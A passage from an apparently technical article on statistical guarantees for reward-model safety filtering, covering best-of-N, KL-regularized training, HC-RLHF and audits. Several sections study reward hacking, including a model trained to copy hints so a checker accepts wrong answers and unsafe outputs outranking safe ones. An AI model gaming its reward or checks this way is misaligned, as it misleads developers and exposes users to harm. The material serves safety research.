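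The cases that reach a reviewer are also harder than average. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on the cases their system decided, compared with 82% on the cases where it abstained. A reviewer's error rate is therefore likely to be higher on abstained cases than on ordinary ones.

The reviewer never sees mistakes that the reward model makes with high confidence. Jev, the commercial judge described earlier, confidently passed 11.2% of harmful responses, and improving the stronger judge behind it could not have caught those. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, escalating the most uncertain 42.5% of all pairs raised accuracy on the safety pairs only from 89.4% to 90.0%, while escalating the same number at random raised it to 91.6%. This is probably because the reward model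 was confident about most safety pairs, including some it got wrong, so few of them went to the stronger judge.

Better confidence scores would help, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which also proposes that weak judges ask for guidance, describes language models as unreliable at reporting their uncertainty. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the judge called it a "well-documented fact" that Steve Carell voiced a cartoon character actually voiced by Johnny Depp. A web search corrected the verdict, but a system that measured confidence by such wording would not have searched.

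To see the effect of a fallible reviewer in the bell-curve example, suppose there are 10,000 outputs, 500 of them unsafe. Of the outputs they receive, the reviewer approves 10% of the unsafe ones and 95% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe outputs | Safe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 9,500 |
| Reward model approves | 5 | 7,125 |
| Reward model refuses | 375 | 95 |
| Reward model escalates | 120 | 2,280 |
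| Reviewer approves | 12 | 2,166 |
| Approved in the end | 17 | 9,291 |

The reviewer rescues 2,166 safe outputs but also lets through 12 unsafe ones, so the false-approval rate of the whole system is 17 in 500, or 3.4%, although the reward model's own rate is 1%. If the reviewer approves 30% of the unsafe outputs instead, perhaps because the cases are hard or because approving has become a habit, the rate rises to 8.2%. With a perfect reviewer it is still 1%. In general,

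total false-approval rate = direct approval rate + escalation rate × reviewer's approval rate,

where all three rates on the right are for unsafe outputs, and the reviewer's rate counts only those that were escalated.

To guarantee a limit on the total, the developer has to send unsafe calibration examples through the whole system, including the reviewers, and count the final approvals. The binomial bound then applies to the fixed system, provided that its errors on different examples are independent and the reviewers work as they would in normal use, without knowing which cases are tests.

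A stricter upper threshold may not be enough to meet that limit. If the reward model in the example approved nothing itself, 125 unsafe outputs would go to the reviewer, who would approve 10% of them, so the total rate would still be 2.5%. To get it down to 1%, the developer would have to find a reviewer who approves at most 4% of these outputs, or raise the lower threshold and refuse more safe outputs without review.

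## What happens when a policy is trained against the reward model

A threshold that works for one language model can fail once the developer trains that model to score well. The calibration outputs came from the base policy, which is the model before optimization. Users receive outputs from the optimized policy, which is either a retrained model or a selection procedure such as best-of-N. The guarantee breaks down step by step:

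1. The developer labels outputs from the base policy and sets a threshold that at most 1% of its unsafe outputs pass.
2. The unsafe outputs that pass are the reward model's mistakes. They score as highly as good outputs do.
3. Optimization makes high-scoring outputs more common. It uses only the score, so it favors the mistakes along with the good outputs.
4. An unsafe output from the optimized policy is now more likely to outrank the calibration examples than to fall among them.

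The guarantees rely on a new unsafe output being equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the optimized policy has learned to use a phrase that adds a few points to any response's score, all its unsafe outputs might rank first. The false-approval rate would then be 100%, even though the reward model and threshold hadn't changed.

### Feedback covariate shift

Protein engineers have the same problem. An engineer measures how brightly some proteins glow, fits a model that predicts brightness from a protein's sequence, and uses the model to design a brighter protein. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call the resulting mismatch "feedback covariate shift". It arises in three steps:

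1. Training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
2. Those examples determine a new distribution of inputs, usually through a model fitted to them.
3. Test inputs come from the new distribution, but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same.

For a reward model, each input is a prompt with a response, and its label is "safe" or "unsafe". The reward model is trained on human judgments and the policy is trained against the reward model, but the standard for what is unsafe does not change. The trained policy's outputs depend on the training data and follow a different distribution from the outputs before training, so the two sets of scores are not exchangeable.

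A separate calibration set is necessary but not sufficient. Fannjiang and colleagues explain that once the fitted model is fixed, the held-out examples are independent of the new inputs but still come from a different distribution.

The threshold can also make the policy depend on the calibration examples again. Those examples determine the threshold, which shapes the policy if the training reward is one for approved outputs and zero for the rest. A developer can avoid this by training on the raw score, or by using different examples to set the training and release thresholds.

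### Best-of-N and the N-fold limit

Best-of-N is the easiest kind of optimization to analyze, because the model itself does not change. Suppose that every response to a certain prompt is unsafe and that the reward model approves each one independently with a probability of 1%. The highest-scoring of 64 responses passes if any of them does, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 47%.

With 256 samples it is 92%. A user who resubmits a refused request up to 64 times also has a 47% chance of getting an unsafe response.

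There is a general limit to this effect. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-N returns a response y. Let F be the probability that one sample from the base policy scores no higher than y, and let G be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, the probability of returning y is F^N − G^N, because all N samples must score no higher than y, but not all can score lower. This factors into

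(F − G) × (F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)G + … + G^(N−1)).

The first factor is the probability of y under the base policy. The second is a sum of N terms, none larger than 1. Best-of-N therefore makes no response more than N times as probable as it was under the base policy. This holds even with ties, because best-of-N can return y only if y is among the N samples, which happens with probability at most N times the base policy's probability of y.

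Best-of-N sampling makes any output at most N times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the probability that an output is both unsafe and approved also grows at most N-fold. If this joint probability is J under the base policy, it is at most 1 − (1 − J)^N under best-of-N, which is never more than NJ. The prompts must come from the same distribution in both cases.

The limit does not apply to the false-approval rate. Suppose 2% of the base policy's responses to each prompt are unsafe and 1% of those pass, so 2 responses in 10,000 are both unsafe and approved. Suppose these score higher than any safe response. Best-of-64 then returns one of them 1.27% of the time, just under the limit of 1.28%. It almost never returns an unsafe response that fails the threshold, because that would require a batch with no safe responses. Nearly all the unsafe responses it returns are therefore approved,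 so the false-approval rate rises from 1% to almost 100%.

The false-approval rate is good to bound when setting a threshold, but a developer who then optimizes against the reward model should first convert it into a joint rate. In this example, the developer would multiply the 1% false-approval rate by 2%, an upper estimate of the unsafe fraction, and then multiply the result by N.

Certifying a low joint rate for a large N takes many labels. Guaranteeing a joint rate of at most 1% for best-of-64 this way requires the base policy's joint rate to be at most about 0.016%. Certifying that base rate, with a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, takes about 19,200 labelled outputs, none of them both unsafe and approved.

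### Reinforcement learning

The same argument works for any optimized policy with a bounded likelihood ratio. If no output is more than M times as probable under the optimized policy as under the base policy, the probability that an output is both unsafe and approved by the reward model increases by at most a factor of M.

Reinforcement learning usually penalizes a policy for moving away from the base policy. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two policies over the optimized policy's outputs. The best policy under this penalty has a known formula, which Beirami and colleagues also give. It multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, no response becomes more than e^(R/β) times as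 probable as it was under the base policy.

Whether this helps depends heavily on β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.5, the factor is about 7.4. Guaranteeing a joint rate of 1% after training then requires a base rate of at most 0.14%, which a developer could certify with about 2,200 labelled outputs. With a β of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the developer would need 6.6 million labelled outputs for the same guarantee. Raw reward scores often have no fixed range, and then there is no such factor unless the developer clips them.

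The formula describes a perfectly optimized policy, but real training can produce a different one. With an all-or-nothing reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every approved response to a prompt by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad responses among them stays the same. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), training a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, changed this mix almost completely.

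The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the automatic checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint earned full reward. In the examples the model first learned from, 30% of the answers were correct, 30% were wrong but accepted, and 40% were rejected. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The errors here were wrong digits, but a reward model that approves unsafe text creates the same incentive.

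Moya and colleagues identify two reasons accepted errors can displace correct answers. First, an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones may favor accepted errors even more, because a model's parameters affect many responses at once. Second, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so updates favor them more strongly as that share grows. In one simulation, correct answers became more common when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correct answers became more common and then less common, and when 50% were wrong, correct answers declined throughout.

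The training record contains prompts, responses and the reward model's verdicts, and it would look the same whether all the accepted answers were right or many were wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that an alarm based only on this record goes off equally often in both cases. Rising reward is therefore no evidence of safety, and a developer needs new labels to tell the cases apart. When Moya and colleagues steered training away from errors using correct labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of test answers were correct.

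### Why a limit on average divergence gives less

Developers often report the KL divergence of a trained model, but a small value does not guarantee safety. The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a few outputs become thousands of times more probable.

By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any event changes by at most √(KL/2). The KL divergence of best-of-64 is at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.17. (Researchers had long treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper limit.) The resulting bound is 126 percentage points, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 100.

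The main weakness is rare outputs, because a policy can make them much more likely with little KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that raising an output's probability from a tiny q to a small fraction a requires a KL divergence of about a × log(a/q). Raising it from one in a million to 1% requires less than 0.1 nats.

The table compares three kinds of limit, each set to the highest value that best-of-4 can reach. It shows how probable a class of unsafe outputs could become under any policy that stays within the limit, if the class has a probability of 0.01% under the base policy.

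| Limit on the optimized policy | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| Every likelihood ratio at most 4 | 0.04% |
| Average squared likelihood ratio at most 2.29 | 1.1% |
| KL divergence at most 0.64 | 10.6% |

The average in the second row is over the base policy's outputs, and subtracting 1 from it gives the chi-squared divergence. Squaring makes large ratios count for much more, so this limit rules out the worst concentration on rare outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared the chi-squared and KL penalties in five environments and reported that the chi-squared penalty often prevented reward hacking better.

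### Filtering first, then ranking

Many systems use one model to filter out unsafe responses and another to pick the best of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study what happens when both models make mistakes. Their system samples N responses, discards those that the safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. If no response passes, it abstains. They call it "safety hacking" when the system returns an unsafe response that passed the filter.

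The outcome depends on which kind of response tends to get the very highest rewards. For a reward level t, let A be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t. Let B be the same probability for an unsafe sample. The system is certain to return an unsafe response if no safe sample that passes exceeds t but at least one unsafe one does. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

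(1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N.

The system is certain *not* to return an unsafe response in the reverse case, when a safe sample that passes exceeds t and no unsafe one does. That gives the upper bound

1 − (1 − B)^N + (1 − A − B)^N.

Both bounds hold at every t, so one can use the t that gives the tightest result. If 1% of samples are unsafe responses that pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the lower bound is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500.

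Wachi and colleagues also prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 100% as N grows if the rewards of unsafe responses have a sufficiently heavier upper tail than those of safe ones. Specifically, there must be reward levels, which can rise with N, above which the expected number of safe samples goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. The models' average accuracy doesn't prevent this. If both models are right about 999 responses in 1,000, but the other one is unsafe, passes the filter and has the highest reward, 3,000 samples are enough to return it 95% of the time.

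In a toy model, 39% of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the other 60%. The true reward is 0.8 for the safe responses that pass and 0.2 for the unsafe ones. The learned reward is the true reward plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe responses and 1.0 for the unsafe ones. Increasing the number of samples from one to 8,192 raised the share of returned responses that were unsafe from 2.3% to 99.96% and lowered the average true reward from 0.79 to 0.20.

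When Wachi and colleagues gave both kinds of response the same noise, safety hacking fell to zero by 32 samples. It also never happened when they removed the unsafe responses that passed the filter. A large N is therefore harmful only when unsafe responses pass the filter and the reward model sometimes greatly overrates them.

### The test on language models

The main experiment used 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests, with 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The filter, Llama Guard 3, passed responses with a safety score of at least 0.95. The first reward model was Beaver, from the Safe RLHF project, and the second was Skywork-Reward-V2. A separate classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, labeled responses as safe or unsafe. The rates below exclude cases in which the system abstained, so they are the share of approvals that were unsafe.

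With a single sample, 9.1% of the returned responses were unsafe. With 256 samples, the rate rose to 13.4% when the candidates were ranked by Beaver and fell to 6.8% when they were ranked by Skywork. The candidates, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were the same in both cases, so only the ranking can explain the difference.

Wachi and colleagues split the unsafe selections into two groups. In the first, no safe response had passed the filter. In the second, at least one safe response had passed, but an unsafe one had a higher reward.

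| Unsafe selections with 256 samples | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| No safe response available | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe response outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

With one sample, all the unsafe selections belong to the first group, where there is no safe response to choose. Drawing more samples nearly eliminates that group, because at least one is usually safe, but it also gives unsafe responses more chances to score higher than the safe ones. Unsafe responses reached the highest rewards more often than safe ones with Beaver, and less often with Skywork.

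The experiment does not explain why the two models rank differently. A likely reason is that Beaver was trained only on helpfulness rankings, with harm left to a separate cost model, so it may score responses higher for complying with harmful requests. If so, a developer should not assume that a safety filter makes it harmless to rank by helpfulness alone.

When ShieldGemma replaced Llama Guard as the filter, the increase with Beaver was smaller, from 12.1% to 14.8%. The joint unsafe-approval rate rose more, from roughly 10.4% to 14.6%, because the system abstained less often with more samples, in 1.3% of cases instead of 14.2%.

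The increases are far below the N-fold limit, which does not constrain the result at these rates with 256 samples. The worst case requires mistakes that outrank every safe response to a prompt, and most mistakes in this experiment did not. However, the rate observed for one pair of models does not guarantee a similar rate for another pair or for a larger N.

### Limiting the concentration

Wachi and colleagues also test a remedy called constrained pessimistic sampling. It clips the rewards to a fixed range and picks at random among the responses that pass the filter, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. A parameter β controls how strongly it favors them. No response gets more than 1 + (range/β) times the weight it would have in a purely random choice, however large N is.

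Suppose κ is the unsafe fraction of the responses that pass the filter, and C is the average squared likelihood ratio relative to a random choice among them. They prove that the unsafe share after selection is at most

κ + √((C − 1) × κ(1 − κ)).

In the toy model, κ is 2.5%, the clipped range is 4 and β is 1, so C is at most 5 and the formula gives a limit of about 34%. The limit on individual weights gives a tighter limit of 5 × 2.5% = 12.5%. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. A smaller β lets the method concentrate more on the highest rewards, and with β at 0.02 the rate reached 15% at 8,192 samples.

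Pessimistic sampling limits how much the ranking can add to the filter's errors, but it cannot remove those errors. Even a random choice returns an unsafe response with probability κ. The method can also increase the share of unsafe responses when the reward model ranks well. With Skywork and 256 samples, 8.7% of the returned responses were unsafe under pessimistic sampling, compared with 6.8% under ordinary selection, because the method also limited the effect of the reward model's useful tendency to rank safe responses higher.

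*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a pessimistic rule can strictly improve on best-of-N, but only in a simplified setting where the true reward is a linear function of normally distributed responses. The result concerns reward, not safety, and the experiment with Skywork shows that it doesn't always hold outside that setting.

The method of Chen and colleagues calibrates on the worst approved response to each prompt. It also limits safety hacking if N is fixed in advance, but people have to label many responses per prompt.

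### A worst-case theorem about learned rewards

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies when a reward model's accuracy on its training data is enough to prevent these problems. It measures the trained policy's regret, which is 0 if the policy earns the highest possible true reward and 1 if it earns the lowest. It calls a data distribution safe if *every* reward model with an average error below ε on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

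If the data distribution gives every possible output some probability, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. If training penalizes moving away from the base policy, a small enough ε guarantees that training improves on the base policy, unless that policy was already optimal.

The sufficient condition requires the average error ε to be smaller than the probability of the rarest output, which is too small for any developer to measure. This condition provably cannot be relaxed by more than a factor of √2. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, already has a probability below 10^−30, and most possible responses are much less likely.

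For a realistic ε, a low average error does not guarantee a safe policy. A data distribution is unsafe if some bad policy produces only outputs that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can then be wrong about all of those outputs and still have a low average error. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers harmful questions but replaces every space in its answers with a cat emoji. The training data would contain almost no such answers, so a reward model could score them highly without being noticeably less accurate.

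Adding the missing style to the data does not solve the problem if there are many styles. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with non-overlapping outputs, no data distribution is safe. For example, if ε is 1%, 100 separate styles of harmful answer are enough, because at least one must make up 1% of the data or less.

Their theorem on RLHF covers training with a KL penalty. It has three premises:

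- The responses used to train the reward model come from the base policy, which gives every response some probability.
- For every prompt, at least one response is bad by the true reward and sufficiently improbable under the base policy.
- The reward model may be *any* function that predicts human choices to within ε on average.

Under these premises, for any penalty weight, some reward model that meets the accuracy requirement leads to a policy with regret of at least L. The bad response must be rarer for this to hold under a heavier penalty.

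The formula for the optimal policy shows how this happens. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a billion, β is 0.1, and the reward model scores it 2.5 points above all other responses. The formula multiplies its probability by e^25, about 72 billion, before rescaling, so the optimized policy produces it almost 99% of the time. Yet only about two in a billion of the reward model's training comparisons would involve this response, so the mistake would hardly affect the average error.

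### What a defender of regularized training can reply

The theorem shows that a harmful reward model exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. A reward model that penalizes bomb-making instructions in English, for example, may well also penalize them when they include cat emojis. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the learning procedure as a black box and that deep learning often does better than the worst case. They describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses.

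This is a good reason to expect many trained policies to behave better than the theorem's worst case, but it does not restore the guarantee. The calibration methods are valuable because they hold for any reward model, whatever mistakes it makes. A developer who relies on the reward model generalizing well loses that advantage and needs evidence that the particular model does so.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates are not very rare. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the base policy and being no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy arbitrarily better, provided that true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit.

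The scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 and the KL divergence by 13.35, so a policy trained with a KL penalty would have gained little from it. However, the researchers doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and their search covered only one reward model and one method of attack. A light tail also limits only how much reward a mistake can earn, while an unsafe output is approved if it scores above the threshold at all.

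The defender's best reply is to limit the rewards during training, because the theorem assumes that a rare response can receive any score. If the developer clips all rewards to between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the one-in-a-billion response can become at most about 22,000 times as probable, which raises its probability to only about 0.002%. Clipping does not protect against mistakes that are already common, or against rare mistakes if there are many of them. A class of unsafe, approved responses that together make up one in 10,000 of the base policy's outputs could still come to dominate the trained policy's outputs.

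The labels don't all have to come from the base policy. Once training has finished, the developer can freeze the optimized policy and label a fresh sample of its outputs to check directly whether training led the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

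## Testing the trained policy on fresh samples

A developer can test an optimized policy directly, in four steps:

1. Stop training and fix everything that affects what users receive: the policy, the reward model, the threshold and, for best-of-N, the number of samples.
2. Draw n new prompts at random from the kind the system will receive, and collect one final output for each.
3. Have people label the approved outputs without seeing the scores. A rejected output can't be an unsafe approval, so it needs no label here.
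4. Count the unsafe approvals, k, and find the rate b at which the chance of k or fewer in n outputs is exactly δ. The true joint unsafe-approval rate is above b for at most a fraction δ of samples.

If none of the n sampled outputs is an unsafe approval (k = 0), the upper bound b on the rate of unsafe approvals solves (1 − b)^n = δ, where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. With 3,000 outputs and a δ of 5%, b is about 0.1%. One unsafe approval raises it to 0.16%, and five raise it to 0.35%.

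The bound does not depend on how far training has moved the policy, so it needs far fewer labelled outputs than the limits based on likelihood ratios. With those limits, guaranteeing a joint rate of at most 1% took about 19,200 labelled outputs from the base policy for best-of-64, and 6.6 million for reinforcement learning with a β of 0.1. The direct test takes 299 outputs from the trained policy in both cases, if none is an unsafe approval.

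The prompts have to be new, because training may have improved the policy more on its training prompts than on others. The labels have to be independent of the reward model, because a policy trained against that model tends to produce outputs that the model scores incorrectly. Unsafe outputs that annotators miss still weaken the bound.

### When the new policy produces few unsafe outputs

Bounding the false-approval rate requires unsafe outputs from the new policy, and a sample may contain very few. Suppose 15 of the 3,000 outputs are unsafe and the reward model rejects them all. The joint rate is at most 0.1%, but the bound on the false-approval rate is 18%, because it rests on only 15 examples. If the sample contains no unsafe outputs, there is no bound. To lower the bound to 1%, the developer needs 299 unsafe outputs, all rejected by the reward model. If 0.5% of outputs are unsafe, that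 means labelling about 60,000 outputs, including those the reward model rejects. Unsafe outputs from the base policy can't make up the shortage, because they may be of a different kind.

The joint rate is therefore the more practical target after training, but it rises if users send a larger share of harmful prompts. A developer can allow for this by testing each type of prompt separately. Suppose a test finds no unsafe approvals for 3,000 ordinary prompts and 12 for 3,000 harmful ones. With a δ of 2.5% for each test, the bounds are 0.12% and 0.70%. If harmful prompts make up 2% of the total, the joint rate is at most 0.13%, and if they rise to 20%, it is at most 0.24%. This still assumes that the prompts within each type stay similar.

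### Testing many checkpoints

Training produces many saved versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and a developer may test them until one passes. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a joint rate just above the permitted 0.1%, and a checkpoint passes if 3,000 outputs contain no unsafe approvals. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 92%. Even if all 50 had a joint rate of 0.2%, the chance would be 12%.

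The Bonferroni correction gives each of k candidates an error allowance of δ/k. For 50 candidates and a limit of 0.1%, each candidate then needs 6,905 outputs without an unsafe approval instead of 2,995, which is about 345,000 outputs in total. Choosing one candidate with other data, such as automated scores, and labeling only that candidate's outputs takes far fewer human labels.

If the number of tests is not known in advance, test number j can use an allowance of 6δ/(π²j²). These allowances add up to at most δ, however many tests are run. To establish the same limit, the first test needs about 3,500 clean outputs and the tenth about 8,100.

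None of these corrections helps if the labelled outputs are used for training. Suppose the test finds three unsafe approvals, and the developer trains the policy to refuse those three prompts and repeats the test on the same 3,000 prompts. The count may drop to zero even though the policy is no safer on other prompts. Once anyone has used the labelled outputs to change the policy, the reward model or the threshold, the next test needs new prompts.

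The one exception is that the same prompts can test up to k candidates, at δ/k each, if the developer learns only whether each candidate passed and stops at the first pass. Until a candidate passes, every result is "fail", so the developer learns nothing about the prompts that could shape the next candidate.

### HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build the separation between training and testing into Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian framework for designing learning algorithms, which keeps the probability of returning an unacceptable solution at or below δ. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the framework lets users state a limit directly, such as a 5% probability of harm, instead of tuning penalty weights by trial and error.

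HC-RLHF works as follows:

1. It splits the prompts into a set for candidate selection and a set for the safety test.
2. On the selection prompts, it trains a policy to earn high helpfulness rewards while keeping the mean cost, plus a margin, at or below a limit τ. The margin is deliberately large, so that the policy is likely to pass the test.
3. On the test prompts, it samples responses from the trained policy, scores them with the cost model and computes an upper bound on the mean cost.
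4. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the policy. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the base model.

The upper bound comes from Student's t-test. It is the sample mean plus t × s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test responses, and t is about 1.28 for a δ of 10% and a large m. With 4,000 responses and a standard deviation of 10, the margin is 0.2, so a policy passes a limit of zero if its sample mean is at most −0.2. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero whatever τ is, which is correct only when τ is zero.)

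By the theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a policy whose true mean cost exceeds τ is at most δ. Such a policy can pass the test only if the upper bound on its mean cost falls below the true mean, which happens with probability at most δ.

This limits how often the procedure returns a bad policy, but it doesn't limit the share of returned policies that are bad. If every candidate has a mean cost just above the limit, about 10% of runs return a policy, and all of those policies are bad. The same is true of any pass-or-fail test with a 10% error allowance.

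### What the HC-RLHF experiments tested

Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with a δ of 10% and a τ of zero. They resampled 1,000 training examples for each run and measured the result on a large held-out set. No run returned a policy with a mean cost above zero.

All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the procedure never used its option to return no policy. A procedure that returned every candidate untested would also have had no failures. The 30 runs drew on the same data and were not independent. If they had been, zero failures would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence.

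In a second experiment, they trained Llama3.2-3B on 72,000 examples, kept 4,000 for the safety test and tried stricter limits.

| Limit on the mean cost (τ) | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met the limit | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF met the limit | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The results suggest that the pessimistic training constraint helps, but Chittepu and colleagues ran only one trial, which they acknowledge can't establish a failure rate. They also had a GPT-4 model compare responses to 100 test prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response as more harmless for 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's for 29, with 25 ties. This comparison is better evidence about harm than the cost scores, although it doesn't test the guarantee.

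### What the HC-RLHF guarantee leaves out

The safety test uses no new labels. It scores new responses with the same cost model that the policy was trained to satisfy, so a response that exploits a mistake in that model counts as safe in the test too.

The limit on the cost also has no fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Adding a constant to every cost would therefore leave the training loss unchanged, but it could make a policy fail the test.

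Even with a perfect cost model, a low mean allows frequent harm. If 95% of responses have a cost of −2 and 5% have a cost of +30, the mean is

0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 30 = −0.4.

With 4,000 test responses, the margin is about 0.14, so this policy would pass about 99% of the time even though one response in 20 is very harmful.

The theorem also assumes that the sample mean follows a bell curve. This is a good approximation for large samples unless rare responses have extreme costs. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a cost of +30 and all the others have a cost of −0.02. The true mean is +0.01, so the policy should fail. But 37% of samples of 1,000 responses contain no harmful response. Such a sample has a mean of −0.02 and no spread, so the policy passes. The chance of wrongly returning it is therefore 37%, not 10%.

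Chittepu and colleagues also give a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only a known range for the costs. For costs between −30 and 30, the margin with 4,000 responses rises to about 1.0. This test doesn't assume a bell curve, but it still checks the mean cost, which harmless responses can pull down enough to hide unsafe ones. If the harmless responses in the earlier example had a cost of −3 instead of −2, the mean would be −1.35, and the policy would still usually pass.

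Human labels of "safe" or "unsafe" would solve both problems. Their mean is the frequency of harm, and the exact binomial bound does not assume a bell curve. For the policy with 5% harmful responses, about 200 of 4,000 labels would be "unsafe", and the bound would be about 5.5%.

In their next paper, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) agree that a limit on the mean can miss rare catastrophes, so they instead compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. Their constraint adds up the improvements at every level of cost and requires the total to reach a minimum, but it ignores the levels at which the new policy is worse. If every response from the reference policy has a cost of zero, the policy with 95% of responses at −2 and 5% at +30 gets a total improvement of 1.9, because the constraint subtracts nothing for the harmful 5%.

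HC-RLHF also assumes that prompts after release will resemble those in the test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues note that harmful prompts may become more common, and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

### Auditing approved outputs

After release, a developer can keep checking the policy by labelling a random sample of approved outputs. The labels give an upper bound on the share of approved outputs that are unsafe. Multiplying this bound by the fraction of outputs approved gives a bound on how often an output is both unsafe and approved. If 500 labelled outputs include no unsafe ones, at most 0.6% of approved outputs from that period are unsafe, with 95% confidence.

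Weekly audits are repeated tests, so each one needs the same δ as the weekly thresholds, about 0.1%. This raises the bound for a clean week to 1.4%.

The sample must be random. User complaints can reveal problems, but they give no bound, because a user who asked for dangerous instructions and got them is unlikely to complain. An audit of approved outputs can't measure the false-approval rate or show that the threshold is too strict, because doing either requires labels for a random sample of rejected outputs.

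### Bounds that hold at every moment

Some statistical methods let a developer check the results after every output without a separate correction for each check. One such method can be described as a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, on each approved output, that it is safe. The gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λα if the output is safe and by 1 − λ(1 − α) if it is unsafe, where λ is the size of the bet. If the unsafe share of approvals is α or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the chance of *ever* reaching 1/δ dollars is at most δ. Reaching that sum at any point is therefore evidence that the unsafe share is below α.

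With α and δ both at 5% and a λ of 0.53, each safe output adds 2.6% to the gambler's money and each unsafe one halves it. The gambler reaches $20 after 116 safe outputs in a row. A single test with a fixed sample size needs 59 safe outputs, so being able to check the results at any time roughly doubles the minimum. Each unsafe output raises the number of safe outputs needed by about 27.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, run one such bet for each of 15 confidence thresholds. To correct for testing 15 thresholds, they require each bet to reach a sum at least 15 times as high as a single bet would need. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose bet has reached that sum, and releases nothing if none has.

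The paper's example is a hospital using a model that continues to train on the hospital's own cases, under a contract that allows at most 5% of released answers to be wrong. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of released answers that are wrong never exceeds α plus a slack term. The slack shrinks as more answers are released, but the theorem doesn't specify two of the constants in it. If both were 1 and δ were 10%, the slack would be about 10 percentage points after 500 releases and 2 after 10,000, which is a lot for a 5% limit.

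Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight benchmarks, using an automatic checker to compare each answer with the correct one.

| Benchmark | Wrong without filtering | Limit | Answers released | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 31.5% | 20% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 23.9% | 20% | 63.5% | 15.1% |
| TAT-QA (financial arithmetic) | 25.7% | 20% | 49.9% | 8.2% |
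| MedNLI (clinical notes) | 21.0% | 20% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 5.0% | 5% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
| HEAD-QA (health exams) | 26.0% | 20% | 62.2% | 16.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 10.0% | 10% | 56.2% | 7.8% |
| CaseHOLD (case law) | 34.0% | 25% | 49.8% | 20.3% |

The method had no violations in 480 runs across these and other limits. But the limits in the table suit the models' error rates. At the hospital's limit of 5%, the method released answers only on GSM8K and refused everything on all four medical benchmarks. It also refused everything in 9 of 16 tests with deliberately difficult orderings of the questions. Refusing is the right response when no threshold is safe enough, but it would leave the hospital without a working product.

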